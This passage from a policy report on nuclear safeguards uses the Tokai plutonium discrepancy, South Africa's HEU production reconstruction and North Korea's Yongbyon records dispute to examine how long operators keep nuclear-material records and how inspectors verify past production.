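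A shipper/receiver difference can still indicate missing plutonium. If someone removed plutonium from the fuel before the plant measured it, the loss would appear in the accounts only in this difference, so an inspector who looked only at the MUF would miss it.

### From waste samples to a corrected report

The IAEA began inspecting Tokai in 1977 and started a 28-item improvement plan there in 1987. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson 2009), a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says the plan exposed how little the IAEA still knew about the plant's operations. The designers had not made safeguards a priority, and inspectors had to fit their equipment into a finished building.

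In 1996 Japan agreed to let the IAEA take random samples of the liquid waste that the plant had sent to its storage tanks in earlier years. The results, which the IAEA gave Japan in 1998, differed from the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. While the plant was shut from 1997 to 2000, the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and the operator studied how to prepare and analyse waste samples more accurately. They also formed a working group on the causes of the shipper/receiver difference.

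The public explanation changed between January and April 2003. In January an official attributed 94 kg to liquid waste and 29 kg to decay, which left 83 kg. He suggested that the rest might be on the fuel tubes or in waste due to be fixed in glass, or might reflect errors in the original estimates. The working group then estimated the amounts on the tubes and in the waste due to be fixed in glass.

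| Item | Plutonium (kg) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative difference, 1977 to September 2002 | 206 | Calculated shipments minus input measurements |
| Sludge that bypassed the input tank | − 106 | Analysis of liquid waste and an evaluation of waste already in glass |
| Decay before 1994 | − 29 | Evaluation of losses between shipment and input measurement |
| Plutonium on hulls | − 12 | Neutron measurements |
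| Remaining difference | 59 | Not divided between causes |

The Japan Times reported that the ministry called the discrepancy a computational error, and described the difference as 59 kg rather than 206 kg. This is misleading because most of the 147 kg between the two figures was real plutonium that the plant had sent to waste without measuring it properly.

### How the working group explained 147 kg

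The sludge figure came mostly from new measurements of old waste. The tanks held 94 kg of plutonium, and waste already moved to the plant's glass-making facility contained another 17 kg, for a total of 110 kg after rounding. Of this, 4 kg had reached the waste by the normal route, through the input tank and the plutonium extraction stage, so the plant had already counted it as received. The working group therefore subtracted only the other 106 kg from the shipper/receiver difference.

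The operator also had to enter the correction on both sides of the plant's balance. If it had added 106 kg to its waste but not to its receipts, the books would have shown more plutonium leaving the process than entering it, and the MUF would have fallen by 106 kg. Reducing the shipper/receiver difference raised the receipts by the same amount.

Undissolved particles were a known problem. At an earlier reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA found that the operator filtered samples before analysing them and so missed any plutonium in the particles. Ehinger and Johnson described the quantities in such solids as very small, though disputed. At Tokai, the 106 kg equalled about 1.5 per cent of the plutonium extracted. A difference of that proportion would be easy to overlook in one batch, but over twenty-five years the total came to 13 significant quantities.

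Decay is easier to calculate. It mainly affects the short-lived isotope plutonium-241, which turns into another element, americium. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 g of plutonium when it leaves the power station, including 120 g of plutonium-241, and the plant measures it two years later. About 11 g will have decayed, so the two sites' figures would differ by 1.1 per cent even if both were exactly right. Since 1994 the operator had excluded decay from the shipper/receiver difference, but nobody had calculated the earlier losses.

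The operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had developed a neutron monitor for the hulls. Most of the neutrons come from curium-244, which also forms in the fuel, so the operator has to infer the amount of plutonium from the curium reading. Suppose the dissolved fuel contains 300 g of plutonium for every gram of curium-244. If a container of hulls gives a reading equivalent to 0.1 g of curium, the operator infers 30 g of plutonium. If the ratio in the material on the hulls is really 400 to 1, the container actually holds 40 g.

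According to Ehinger and Johnson, specialists were still debating whether the ratio in the liquid also holds for undissolved material on the hulls. The 12 kg figure is therefore probably less certain than it looks in the subtraction. The conversion also depends on someone having measured the ratio in the liquid and kept a record of the result.

### Which records were more than five years old

MEXT did not list the records that the working group consulted or report that any were missing. To calculate the decay loss in one batch, an analyst needs its isotopic composition, the date to which the power station's figure refers, and the date of the input measurement. The decay correction covered fuel from 1977 to 1993, so in April 2003 the newest of these data were more than nine years old and the oldest were about twenty-five. It is impossible to tell from the single total of 29 kg whether the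 group had figures for every batch or estimated some of them from averages.

Old records were less important for locating the sludge, because the waste was still on the site. The operator could sample it again and analyze it with better laboratory methods than it had used in the 1980s. But the tanks held waste from many years, and a sample cannot show how much plutonium arrived in each year. The group therefore had to compare the 94 kg with a shipper/receiver difference covering the whole period in which the tanks had filled. Five years of accounts would not have been enough for that comparison.

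The hulls were also still available, partly because the operator had not followed the IAEA's recommendation to fix them in cement, which would have allowed safeguards on them to end. The operator instead kept them as retained waste. In the early 1990s it built a remotely operated store, from which it could in theory retrieve them for checking, though with difficulty. The IAEA therefore had more to safeguard, but it also kept evidence that would have been much harder to examine in cement.

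### The remaining 59 kg

After the group subtracted everything it could quantify, 59 kg remained, about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium processed. MEXT considered this difference reasonable given errors in the measurements and calculations. It named errors in the burnup codes as a cause but gave no figure for them. The 59 kg may include code errors, input measurement errors and mistakes in the three corrections.

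Analysts can test the codes if they have enough historical data. Ehinger and Johnson reported that analysts studying past shipper/receiver differences at Tokai found biases specific to each type of reactor. One batch cannot show this, because an error of 1 per cent could come from the code, the sample or the input tank. If batches from one type of reactor are too low year after year while batches from another are not, the tank is probably not the cause, since both types of fuel passed through it.

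To correct the old figures, the power companies would have to run a better code with the original data on how long each fuel assembly was in the reactor and at what power. Those records belong to the power companies, as shippers of the fuel, and the reprocessing plant's archive cannot replace them. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's minutes of the April meeting, *第９回原子力委員会定例会議議事録（案）* (2003), the commission's chairman, Fujiie, doubted that shippers and receivers had communicated well enough to test the codes. The ministry's official promised to pass the plant's findings to the power companies.

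The IAEA later adopted a method for Tokai that compares data from the fuel's manufacturer with data from the reprocessing plant. It leaves out the reactor's figures, which the IAEA cannot verify. This removes one source of error but requires even older records. If a factory made an assembly in 1988 and Tokai dissolved it in 2001, the manufacturer's data would be thirteen years old when the inspector needed them. Even if the factory had to keep the data for five years after the fuel left, it could have discarded them in the mid-1990s.

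### The IAEA's conclusion and the criticism

In January 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the agency "remains confident in its conclusion that no nuclear material has been diverted". The IAEA acknowledged that the plant had not adequately measured the plutonium it sent to waste. By April the agency had confirmed the revised figures. The ministry's official told the commission that the IAEA did not regard 59 kg as particularly abnormal, although the agency was reluctant to share details about other countries' plants.

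The plutonium accounts alone could not have justified the IAEA's confidence. The remaining difference of 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities of 8 kg each, and even if errors could plausibly explain all of it, 8 kg could still have been lost. MEXT pointed to other evidence, including seals, surveillance, inspections, checks of the plant's design, and complementary access under the Additional Protocol. These measures could give the IAEA grounds for thinking that nobody had removed plutonium from the plant.

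Some critics thought the difference was too large for a competent accounting system. OODA Loop's press summary, *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium*, cited experts who found the 3 per cent shortfall surprising because measurements of liquid plutonium normally have an error of 1 per cent or less. That error range applies only to the plant's measurements, since the power stations' figures came from calculations. But the experts had reason to be surprised, because 106 kg of the shortfall came from a waste stream the plant had failed to measure properly.

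Tokai had faced similar doubts in 1994, when critics objected to about 70 kg of plutonium held up in the glove boxes of a fuel production line there, separate from the 206 kg. The physicist Jinzaburo Takagi, who led the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, said that a discrepancy of that size cast doubt on Japan's nuclear controls, and complained that North Korea faced attack over smaller amounts. WISE International reported that officials admitted they had known about the build-up since 1988. They disclosed it only after the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group, asked about it.

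Delay was also the main complaint in 2003, and Japanese officials largely accepted it. MEXT wrote that the time taken to correct the accounts was regrettable. One commissioner, Endo, called for faster action and warned that the new plant at Rokkasho would process 800 tons of fuel, far more than Tokai. Another, Kimoto, said the 206 kg had astonished her and other countries would regard Japan with suspicion. She asked whether the operator had recognised the problem before the IAEA raised it. The official replied that the operator probably knew there would be a difference, but he could not say it had expected such a large one.

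### What a five-year archive would have contained

The difference averaged about 8 kg a year, or one significant quantity, over the plant's first twenty-five years. That was only 3 per cent of the plutonium extracted, so staff could plausibly blame the burnup codes in any one year. But someone adding up the annual figures could have noticed the trend long before 2003.

The IAEA should have been able to calculate the total plutonium difference from the state's reports. But it needed the underlying measurement records, which stayed at the plant, to explain that total.

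A retention period measured in calendar years can cover little actual operation if a plant shuts down for part of it. If the operator had kept each record for only five years, its archive at the end of September 2002 would have gone back to the autumn of 1997. The plant was shut from 1997 to 2000, so the archive would have covered only about two years of reprocessing. The operator would have lost all the data for the decay correction and most of the records needed to look for biases by reactor type.

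A rule like Euratom's, which does not apply in Japan, would have worked better for the waste. Some plutonium from many batches ended up in the waste tanks, so the operator could not have safely discarded a batch's input records once the separated plutonium had left the site. It would have had to keep them until five years after the waste had also gone, which could be a very long time. Tokai reprocessed its last fuel in 2007 and moved to decommissioning in 2018. Kato, Shimizu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process*, expected decommissioning to take 70 years, and the operator still had liquid waste to turn into glass.

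## South Africa: reconstructing past production from operating records

The IAEA had inspected the Tokai plant since it opened, but South Africa's pilot enrichment plant, near Pretoria, ran outside safeguards for its whole working life, from the end of 1974 to February 1990. From 1978 it made highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235 and includes the material used in bombs.

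South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 16 September. It submitted its initial report six weeks later, and the IAEA then had to judge whether the plant had made more HEU than the report accounted for. The IAEA's best evidence was old plant records that no safeguards rule had required anyone to keep.

### Why a 1991 inventory raised questions about 1978

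Weighing the HEU that South Africa had declared could not show whether the country had declared all its HEU. In September 1991 the General Conference, the annual meeting of IAEA member states, asked the Director General to verify that the inventory was complete. He appointed a team of senior safeguards staff. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), published in the IAEA's Bulletin, describes the team's work.

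At first, the team did not know what much of the HEU had been for. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and made the uranium core of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling in February 1990. The last of the HEU left the state arms company, Armscor, ten days before the safeguards agreement entered into force. De Klerk disclosed the programme only on 24 March 1993, sixteen months after the IAEA began inspections.

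Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), argued that the NPT applies only from the date of accession, so his country had no duty to reveal a weapons programme it had already ended. But he accepted that the IAEA had to examine past production. Uranium-235 hardly decays, so any HEU hidden in 1979 would still have been weapons material in 1991, and South Africa's safeguards agreement required the country to declare it.

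### Records that nobody had to keep

The AEC first offered the pilot plant's operating records. The team thought these insufficient and also obtained the plant's accounting records and data on its electricity consumption and on uranium flows, including imports. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), many of the records went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed", although comprehensive agreements require operators to keep them for only five years.

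The five-year clause offered even less protection than that comparison suggests. The agreement entered into force nineteen months after the pilot plant closed, so it imposed no retention duty while the plant was running. Even a five-year rule that had applied from the start would have been too short, because the plant produced HEU for about 115 months in all, according to a chronology based on South African statements in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1994).

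| Period of HEU production | Months | In a five-year archive in September 1991? |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 to August 1979 | 19 | No |
| July 1981 to June 1986 | 59 | No |
| December 1986 to February 1990 | 38 | Yes |

By September 1993, when the IAEA reported its main conclusions, a five-year archive would have covered only the last seventeen months of production.

The AEC may have kept the records for engineering reasons. Stumpf described the pilot plant as a test bed for a larger, semi-commercial enrichment plant, and the larger plant's designers would have wanted to know how the pilot plant had performed.

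The archive was too large to read in full, so the team checked randomly selected records for consistency and reviewed in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. By 1993 it had examined many thousands of records, and the AEC had given the IAEA copies of several thousand.

### A balance that depended on the waste

An enrichment plant does not create uranium-235. It divides natural uranium into a *product* with more of it and a depleted stream, called *tails*, with less. If nothing is lost, the uranium-235 must balance:

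F × x<sub>F</sub> = P × x<sub>P</sub> + T × x<sub>T</sub>

F, P and T are the quantities of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and each x is the fraction of that uranium that is uranium-235. If a plant makes several products, each has its own P term. An inspector who knows the feed and the tails can calculate how much uranium-235 should be in the product and compare that with the declaration.

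The calculation is very sensitive to the concentration of uranium-235 in the tails. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235, and makes HEU enriched to 90 per cent. The middle row below uses the average tails concentration that the AEC published for the pilot plant, 0.456 per cent. The other rows use values one standard deviation (0.071 percentage points) above and below that average.

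| Uranium-235 in the tails (%) | Uranium-235 left in the tails (kg) | Uranium-235 in the HEU (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.385 | 3.84 | 3.27 |
| 0.456 | 4.55 | 2.56 |
| 0.527 | 5.26 | 1.85 |

Cochran learned from other sources that the pilot plant had produced about 370,000 kg of tails. Multiplying this by 0.071 per cent gives 263 kg of uranium-235, the standard deviation in the HEU calculation from this one cause. Two standard deviations are 526 kg, the uncertainty the AEC published.

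The plant measured its tails badly because its managers thought them almost worthless. The AEC had accounted for its enriched product by the methods usual in safeguards at the time, but it had no formal quality control programme for its tails measurements. The concentration of uranium-235 in the tails varied from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent over the years. Staff filled the storage cylinders in layers and did not mix the contents, so a sample from one layer gave little information about the rest. Cochran counted some 600 cylinders and Stumpf more than 270.

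The team left the AEC's yearly figures for material unaccounted for (MUF) out of its evaluation because they were so uncertain. The AEC had calculated them for financial audits, and managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain equipment or move material to where staff could measure it.

### How large was the discrepancy?

In 1992 the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the pilot plant's uranium-235 balance but did not give its size. The agency thought the poor accounting for the tails might be the cause.

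The best published indication of the discrepancy's size is indirect. The AEC, responding to press reports, said that its 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran concluded that the discrepancy was less than 105 kg of uranium-235, and probably more than 88 kg, since officials could otherwise have said "more than six times". The lower bound depends heavily on the AEC's choice of words, and he acknowledged that the true figure might be lower. He also inferred that South Africa had declared less HEU than the balance implied, because a difference in the other direction would hardly have worried anyone.

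The IAEA's significant quantity for HEU is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, so 105 kg is about four significant quantities. Cochran estimated that the missing amount was enough for two weapons, because the simple design South Africa used needs a lot of uranium.

A difference of about 100 kg was statistically unremarkable, at 0.4 standard deviations. This is weak reassurance, because an alarm set at two standard deviations would go off only about one time in twenty if 100 kg of uranium-235 had been removed. The balance could neither support an accusation nor clear South Africa, so the team needed a method that did not depend on the enrichment tails.

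### Working out what the plant could have made

The second method estimated how much HEU the plant could have produced, given how it had actually run. An IAEA enrichment analyst, identified only as Rich, described the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training video from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). He reconstructed fifteen years of operation from the records, accounted for estimated losses, and calculated how much the plant could reasonably have produced. He learned what South Africa had declared only after he had his own figure, so he could not have adjusted his assumptions, even unconsciously, to match the declaration.

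The IAEA did not publish the calculation, but its general form is simple. Engineers measure an enrichment plant's output in *separative work units*, a measure of how much separation the plant has done. Cochran estimated that the pilot plant did about 1,225 units in an average month of operation and that each kilogram of 90 per cent HEU took about 158 units, so a month of HEU production came to nearly 8 kg. The analyst has to work out, period by period, how much of the plant was running, what it was making, and how much was lost.

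Ignoring the interruptions would lead to a large overestimate of HEU production. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, and operations stopped until April 1980. The plant then needed another fifteen months before staff could withdraw HEU again. An outsider who assumed normal production for those 23 months would have overestimated HEU production by about 180 kg. In the second half of 1986 the plant made low enriched uranium for power reactor fuel, and assuming it was making HEU then would have added about 45 kg to the overestimate. The logs showing when the plant was idle or making other material were at least as useful to South Africa as to the inspectors.

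The plant also performed worse than its design suggested. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, puts its actual capacity closer to 10,000 separative work units a year than to 20,000, because enriched uranium collected on filters and separated material remixed. The AEC gave the team technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials. These reports were written for the plant's own engineers while it was running, which makes them more convincing than an explanation prepared for inspectors in 1992 would have been.

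To test the reconstruction, the team compared records of electricity use, operating conditions, feed and product, and which parts of the plant were available and when. In 1992 the IAEA found these consistent with one another and with the declared production. But the electricity data began only in 1980, so they could not confirm the first nineteen months of HEU production, which supplied the first weapon.

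The team also had to rule out the use of low enriched uranium as feed, because a plant that starts with it can make far more HEU for the same effort. South Africa had imported some in 1981 outside safeguards. The AEC said it had used this uranium only for reactor fuel, blending some of it with its own HEU. The records supported this, and the team's samples contained no sign that the imported uranium had gone into the enrichment plants.

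### Narrowing the gap

After its 1992 report, the team made four more visits, during which it again reviewed the records of particular operating and shutdown periods and discussed them with AEC officials. These clarifications greatly reduced the discrepancy, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The IAEA now found it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 in the pilot plant's products and tails matched the feed. It also judged production capacity to be consistent with the declared HEU.

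The IAEA gave no figure for the discrepancy before or after the reduction, and it did not list the corrections. Later figures may explain part of the discrepancy. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright 2015) put total production at about 993 kg of HEU, containing 677 kg of uranium-235, compared with the 921 kg or so of HEU that South Africa stated in 1991. Albright attributed the additional 70 kg or so to material that staff recovered, identified or measured after the plant closed. His table has a category of about that size for scrap, filters, powders and revised estimates, containing 30 kg of uranium-235. If all of this material was missing from the original balance, it would explain roughly a third of Cochran's discrepancy, though neither Albright nor Cochran makes that connection.

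The larger enrichment plant also had an apparent discrepancy. The team gave it lower priority because the plant made only low enriched uranium, and the discrepancy was still unresolved in September 1993.

### The weapons papers

South Africa, by contrast, destroyed its weapons records. De Klerk ordered the destruction on 17 March 1993, and officials finished it on 23 March, the day before he told parliament that the programme had existed. The safeguards agreement had been in force for eighteen months, but it requires accounting and operating records for nuclear material and the plants that hold it, which do not include documents such as a drawing of a weapon's firing mechanism.

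Officials had kept the papers that mattered most for the material balance. The dismantling records for the HEU parts were detailed enough for the team to match Armscor's figures with the AEC's accounts. The team audited the transfers between the two organisations and concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had come back. By Albright's figures, such an audit has to reconcile the roughly 478 kg of HEU that went into the programme with 88 kg that became scrap for recycling, 6 kg that was lost and 385 kg that ended up in the seven weapon cores.

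Neither organisation had recorded the natural and depleted uranium transferred to the programme, which staff regarded as ordinary metal of little value. There were also no dismantling records for the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration test. For other devices, the team compared surviving log books and part numbers with handwritten dismantling lists. It found them consistent with the declared scope of the programme, but the evidence for that conclusion is much thinner than for the one about HEU.

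The inspectors recommended destroying any remaining drawings, photographs and parts that could help someone build a weapon. They asked South Africa to keep the other records in the weapons archive for three months, in case questions arose, and then destroy those too. Keeping the records longer would have helped historians and perhaps later inspectors, but it would also have preserved instructions for making a bomb. Enrichment logs are less dangerous to keep, since they mostly record how much material went in and came out.

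### What cooperation could not settle

The IAEA depended heavily on South Africa's help. The state invited inspectors to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", as Stumpf put it. Former plant staff explained chemical problems that outsiders would have struggled to understand from the logs, and PNNL's analyst believed the reconstruction could not have succeeded without their help.

This help also meant that the evidence came largely from the party under investigation. The AEC withheld the shipping documents for uranium it had imported outside safeguards, because it wanted to protect its suppliers. The pilot plant had used some of that uranium as feed before 1980, so the team could not check that part of the feed in its balance against the suppliers' shipping documents.

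Officials could also cooperate on nuclear material while concealing its purpose. In 1992 the team visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and saw a corrugated metal building that its hosts described as an air force store and workshop. The team found no evidence of nuclear testing, and none had taken place, but South Africa later disclosed that it had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s. According to Stumpf, it built a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987, so the inspectors had probably been inside that shed.

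Stumpf described the outcome in September 1993 as a positive verdict by the General Conference. The resolution published by the IAEA was more reserved. In it, the Conference took note of the Director General's report and asked South Africa to continue its policy of full transparency. Cochran still wanted a more accurate measurement of the tails, which South Africa had offered to make. He pointed out that better data might increase the discrepancy as easily as reduce it. The records put an upper limit on how much HEU the plant could have made, but they couldn't show that all the HEU it made was in the declared stores.

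The accounting went on for years after the IAEA's 1993 conclusions. Inspectors and South African staff measured small quantities of HEU in thousands of waste drums, which slightly raised South Africa's declared stock, according to Albright. An initial report can therefore be incomplete even if no material was diverted, because some of it may still be in filters and drums that nobody has measured.

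South Africa's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regulations, 2023* (2023) have since set a much longer retention period for one kind of record. Anyone who holds nuclear material must take stock of it each year and keep the inventory report permanently. These reports would preserve the yearly totals, but not the operating logs the team used to reconstruct the plant's output.

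## North Korea: plutonium production without an agreed operating history

North Korea also ran a reactor, at Yongbyon, for years before its comprehensive safeguards agreement began, but unlike South Africa it did not help the IAEA work out what the reactor had produced. The reactor started up in 1986. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that the reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year. The same site had a reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

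The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, more than six years after North Korea joined the NPT. On 4 May, the country sent its initial report, which declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium. According to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013), North Korea said this plutonium came from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990, which used damaged fuel rods removed during a 70-day shutdown in 1989.

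Ninety grams of plutonium was plausible for a few damaged rods. In Christensen and colleagues' model of the reactor, the core contained about 8.8 kg of plutonium across some 8,000 rods by the time of the shutdown, so 90 grams corresponds to about 80 average rods. But the 70-day shutdown was long enough to unload between half and all of the core.

### Samples that did not match

Inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993. They sampled the separated plutonium and the waste that North Korea showed them, and took wipe samples from the glove boxes where staff had handled plutonium. The plutonium and the waste did not come from the same irradiated fuel or the same campaign, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011). The agency inferred that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. Christensen and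 colleagues put the number of campaigns at three or more, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Reprocessing is a chemical operation, so it does not change the mix of plutonium isotopes. The traces of plutonium left in the waste should therefore have the same mix as the plutonium extracted from the fuel. The mix depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so a mismatch suggests that the waste and the plutonium came from different fuel.

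The usual way to date a separation relies on the decay of plutonium-241 into americium-241, the same decay that explained part of the difference at Tokai. Reprocessing removes nearly all the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is

t = (T / ln 2) × ln(1 + R),

where T is the half-life of plutonium-241, about 14.3 years. The formula ignores the decay of americium-241, which has a half-life of more than 400 years. For a sample analysed in the middle of 1992, it gives:

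| Date of separation | Years since separation | R |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1991 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Mid-1990 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Mid-1989 | 3 | 0.16 |

A single campaign in 1990 should leave a ratio of about 0.10 in every sample. A ratio near 0.05 would be evidence of work in 1991 as well, and a ratio near 0.16 would be evidence of work in 1989. But purifying old plutonium a second time removes the americium and makes the plutonium look newly separated, and incomplete purification makes it look too old. Neither effect would explain why the waste had come from different fuel.

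Dating shows when somebody separated plutonium, but not how much. Three separation campaigns could have produced 300 grams or enough for a bomb. Christensen and colleagues cited an estimate by Albright that the IAEA's data allowed for as much as 14 kg, compared with 8.8 kg in their own model. The two figures probably rest on different assumptions about how hard the reactor ran before 1989, which a power log would show.

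### What the reactor logs would have settled

An analyst with a complete power history can calculate how much plutonium a reactor has made, as the power stations did for Tokai. This works because the number of neutrons that turn uranium-238 into plutonium rises in proportion to the heat produced. The Yongbyon core held about 50 tonnes of uranium. In Christensen and colleagues' model, each tonne had released 178 megawatt-days of heat by the 1989 shutdown, a total of 8,900 megawatt-days, which would have produced 8.8 kg of plutonium, or about one gram per megawatt-day.

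A power history does not show where the plutonium went, so the analyst also needs a record of fuel changes. The table compares the declared history with one in which North Korea replaced the entire core in 1989. The model assumes that the fuel unloaded in 1994 had released 648 megawatt-days of heat per tonne in both cases.

| | A few damaged rods replaced in 1989 | Whole core replaced in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
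| Plutonium in fuel removed in 1989 | about 0.1 kg | 8.8 kg |
| Plutonium in fuel removed in 1994 | 27.7 kg | 27.7 kg |
| Heat produced from 1989 to 1994 | 23,500 megawatt-days | 32,400 megawatt-days |

These histories could give the 1994 fuel the same average burn-up (heat released per tonne), so measuring it would not distinguish them. The power log would, because a fresh core would have had to produce 38 per cent more heat after 1989 to reach that burn-up. The fuel factory's ledger would provide another check, because it should record the roughly 50 tonnes of new fuel needed to replace the core.

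The IAEA needed access to the logs of the 1989 shutdown, and a way to check them in case North Korea had altered them. Their age was not the main obstacle, because in April 1992 they were only three years old and would still have been in an archive that kept records for five years. As in South Africa, no safeguards rule had required anyone to keep the logs, but North Korea's later conduct suggests that they existed.

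### The special inspection request

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, the procedure in the safeguards agreement for going beyond routine access. He asked for specific additional information and for access to two places where the agency believed there was nuclear waste. Rosenthal and colleagues reported that American satellite images had shown two structures near the reprocessing plant that looked like disguised waste stores. In *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), the IAEA explained that it needed access to find out whether North Korea had produced "either grams or kilograms" of plutonium. It also needed to know whether the fuel in the reactor was the original core.

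The waste mattered because it was a physical record of reprocessing. When a plant dissolves spent fuel, most of the fission products go into the liquid waste, so the amount and composition of the waste show how much fuel the plant processed, even if its logs are missing or false.

North Korea agreed to further talks but refused access, saying the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. Blix offered arrangements to protect any military secrets there, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). The IAEA had never carried out a special inspection against a state's wishes, since its only earlier one, in Romania, had been at the government's request. On 25 February the IAEA's Board of Governors declared access essential and urgent. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards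 agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. For the next nine months it let inspectors do little more than maintain cameras and seals. Christensen and colleagues thought in retrospect that the IAEA's request for waste samples and information may have been counterproductive. The request made the dispute public, but the IAEA did not obtain what it had asked for.

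### The fuel discharge of 1994

Measurements of the fuel still in the reactor could have filled in part of the missing operating history. Irradiated rods contain caesium-137, a fission product whose gamma radiation indicates how much heat a rod has produced (its burn-up). Inspectors planned to measure about 300 of the 8,000 rods to map burn-up across the core.

If staff had replaced only the damaged rods in 1989, the map would have shown sharp drops at those positions, because the replacements had spent less time in the reactor. If they had replaced half the core, the drops would have appeared in many more places. If they had replaced all of it, the map would have been smooth, contradicting the claim that most of the fuel dated from 1986.

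The method works only if inspectors know where in the core each rod came from. The centre of a core receives more neutrons than the edge, so an original rod from the edge and a newer rod from the centre can have the same burn-up. In February 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that inspectors would need to select certain rods, keep them apart and secure them for later measurement.

North Korea started unloading the fuel on 7 May 1994 without these measures and told the IAEA five days later. The agency sent inspectors, who could watch the work but could not select rods or record their positions. It then offered three ways to preserve the evidence and found no technical or safety reason to reject any of them. The IAEA judged that North Korea's own proposal would not show whether the fuel was the reactor's first core. Christensen and colleagues thought the operators had deliberately destroyed the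 information about the rods' positions.

In early June Blix reported that the opportunity had been lost and the situation was irreversible. The last fuel left the reactor on 21 June. The IAEA monitored the stored rods with seals and cameras until December 2002. This gave the agency continuity of knowledge about the fuel from 1994 onwards, but not about what had happened in 1989. In the summer of 1994 North Korea also refused to let inspectors audit the reactor's operating records.

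In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze the plutonium plants in exchange for two power reactors. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until it was due to receive the key nuclear components, so the evidence had to be preserved until then. The United Nations' *Report of IAEA* urged North Korea to take whatever steps the agency considered necessary to preserve all information relevant to its initial report. Talks on this made no progress, according to the UN Security Council's *Implementation of the agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1996).

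The demand went well beyond the five-year clause. That clause could have let an operator discard the 1989 logs in 1994, while inspectors were still arguing about the shutdown. Disputes like this one call for a rule like the American ban on destroying records once an agency has asked for them.

### The 18,000 pages

After the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and reprocessed the stored fuel, so the rods were no longer available to measure. During a later round of diplomacy, on 8 May 2008, North Korea gave the American diplomat Sung Kim about 18,000 pages of operating records in Pyongyang, according to the US State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008). The Washington Times (2008) reported 18,822 pages.

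The Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation* reported that the pages included daily logs, production notes and receipts from the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The US State Department dated the earliest to 1986 and expected the records to cover reactor operations and all three reprocessing campaigns. An earlier report in The Washington Times (2008) had put the start at 1990. Records that began then would have left out the disputed shutdown.

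Northwest Asian Weekly's *North Korea hints at transparency — then takes it away* (2008) dated the "three campaigns" in the 2008 documents to 1990, 2003 and 2005, so they were probably not the three that the IAEA had inferred in 1992. If these dates are right, the documents were a more detailed version of North Korea's original, disputed declaration of one campaign before 1992, and the samples that contradicted that declaration would contradict the documents too.

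Kim told reporters that the documents "appear to be a complete set", and an unnamed official told The Jerusalem Post that the first assessment looked "pretty good". Both were talking about whether North Korea had handed over what it had promised, and they spoke before anyone had finished translating the documents. The United States does not appear to have published a final assessment or a finding on the documents' authenticity.

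With logs of this kind, analysts could calculate the plutonium in each core, compare the fuel leaving the reactor with the fuel entering the plant, and look for days on which the two sets of logs did not match. Satellite images could help to check when the reactor was running. Forging eighteen thousand pages consistently would be hard, but the same government controlled both facilities and had had sixteen years since its first declaration to prepare the pages. It could also have altered only a few pages from 1989, which would have been much easier.

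North Korea told American officials in November 2007 that it had produced about 30 kg of plutonium. Low American estimates were reportedly 35–40 kg, and high ones 50–60 kg. Christensen and colleagues, who read the 30 kg as the amount North Korea possessed, thought it seemed to support a full core discharge in 1989. Their own figures make this doubtful. The fuel unloaded in 1994 contained 27.7 kg and the next core 14.6 kg, a total of about 42 kg before reprocessing losses, even without any plutonium from 1989. The 30 kg may exclude plutonium that North Korea had lost or had used in its 2006 nuclear test, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

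Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, said shortly before the handover that a "high degree of confidence" in the total was possible if North Korea cooperated. Inspectors would need to analyse the isotopes in the waste and examine the plant's equipment for plutonium stuck inside. The IAEA had sought much the same evidence in 1993. Later in 2008 North Korea withdrew its offer to let inspectors in, and in April 2009 it ended all cooperation with the IAEA.

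### Nuclear archaeology

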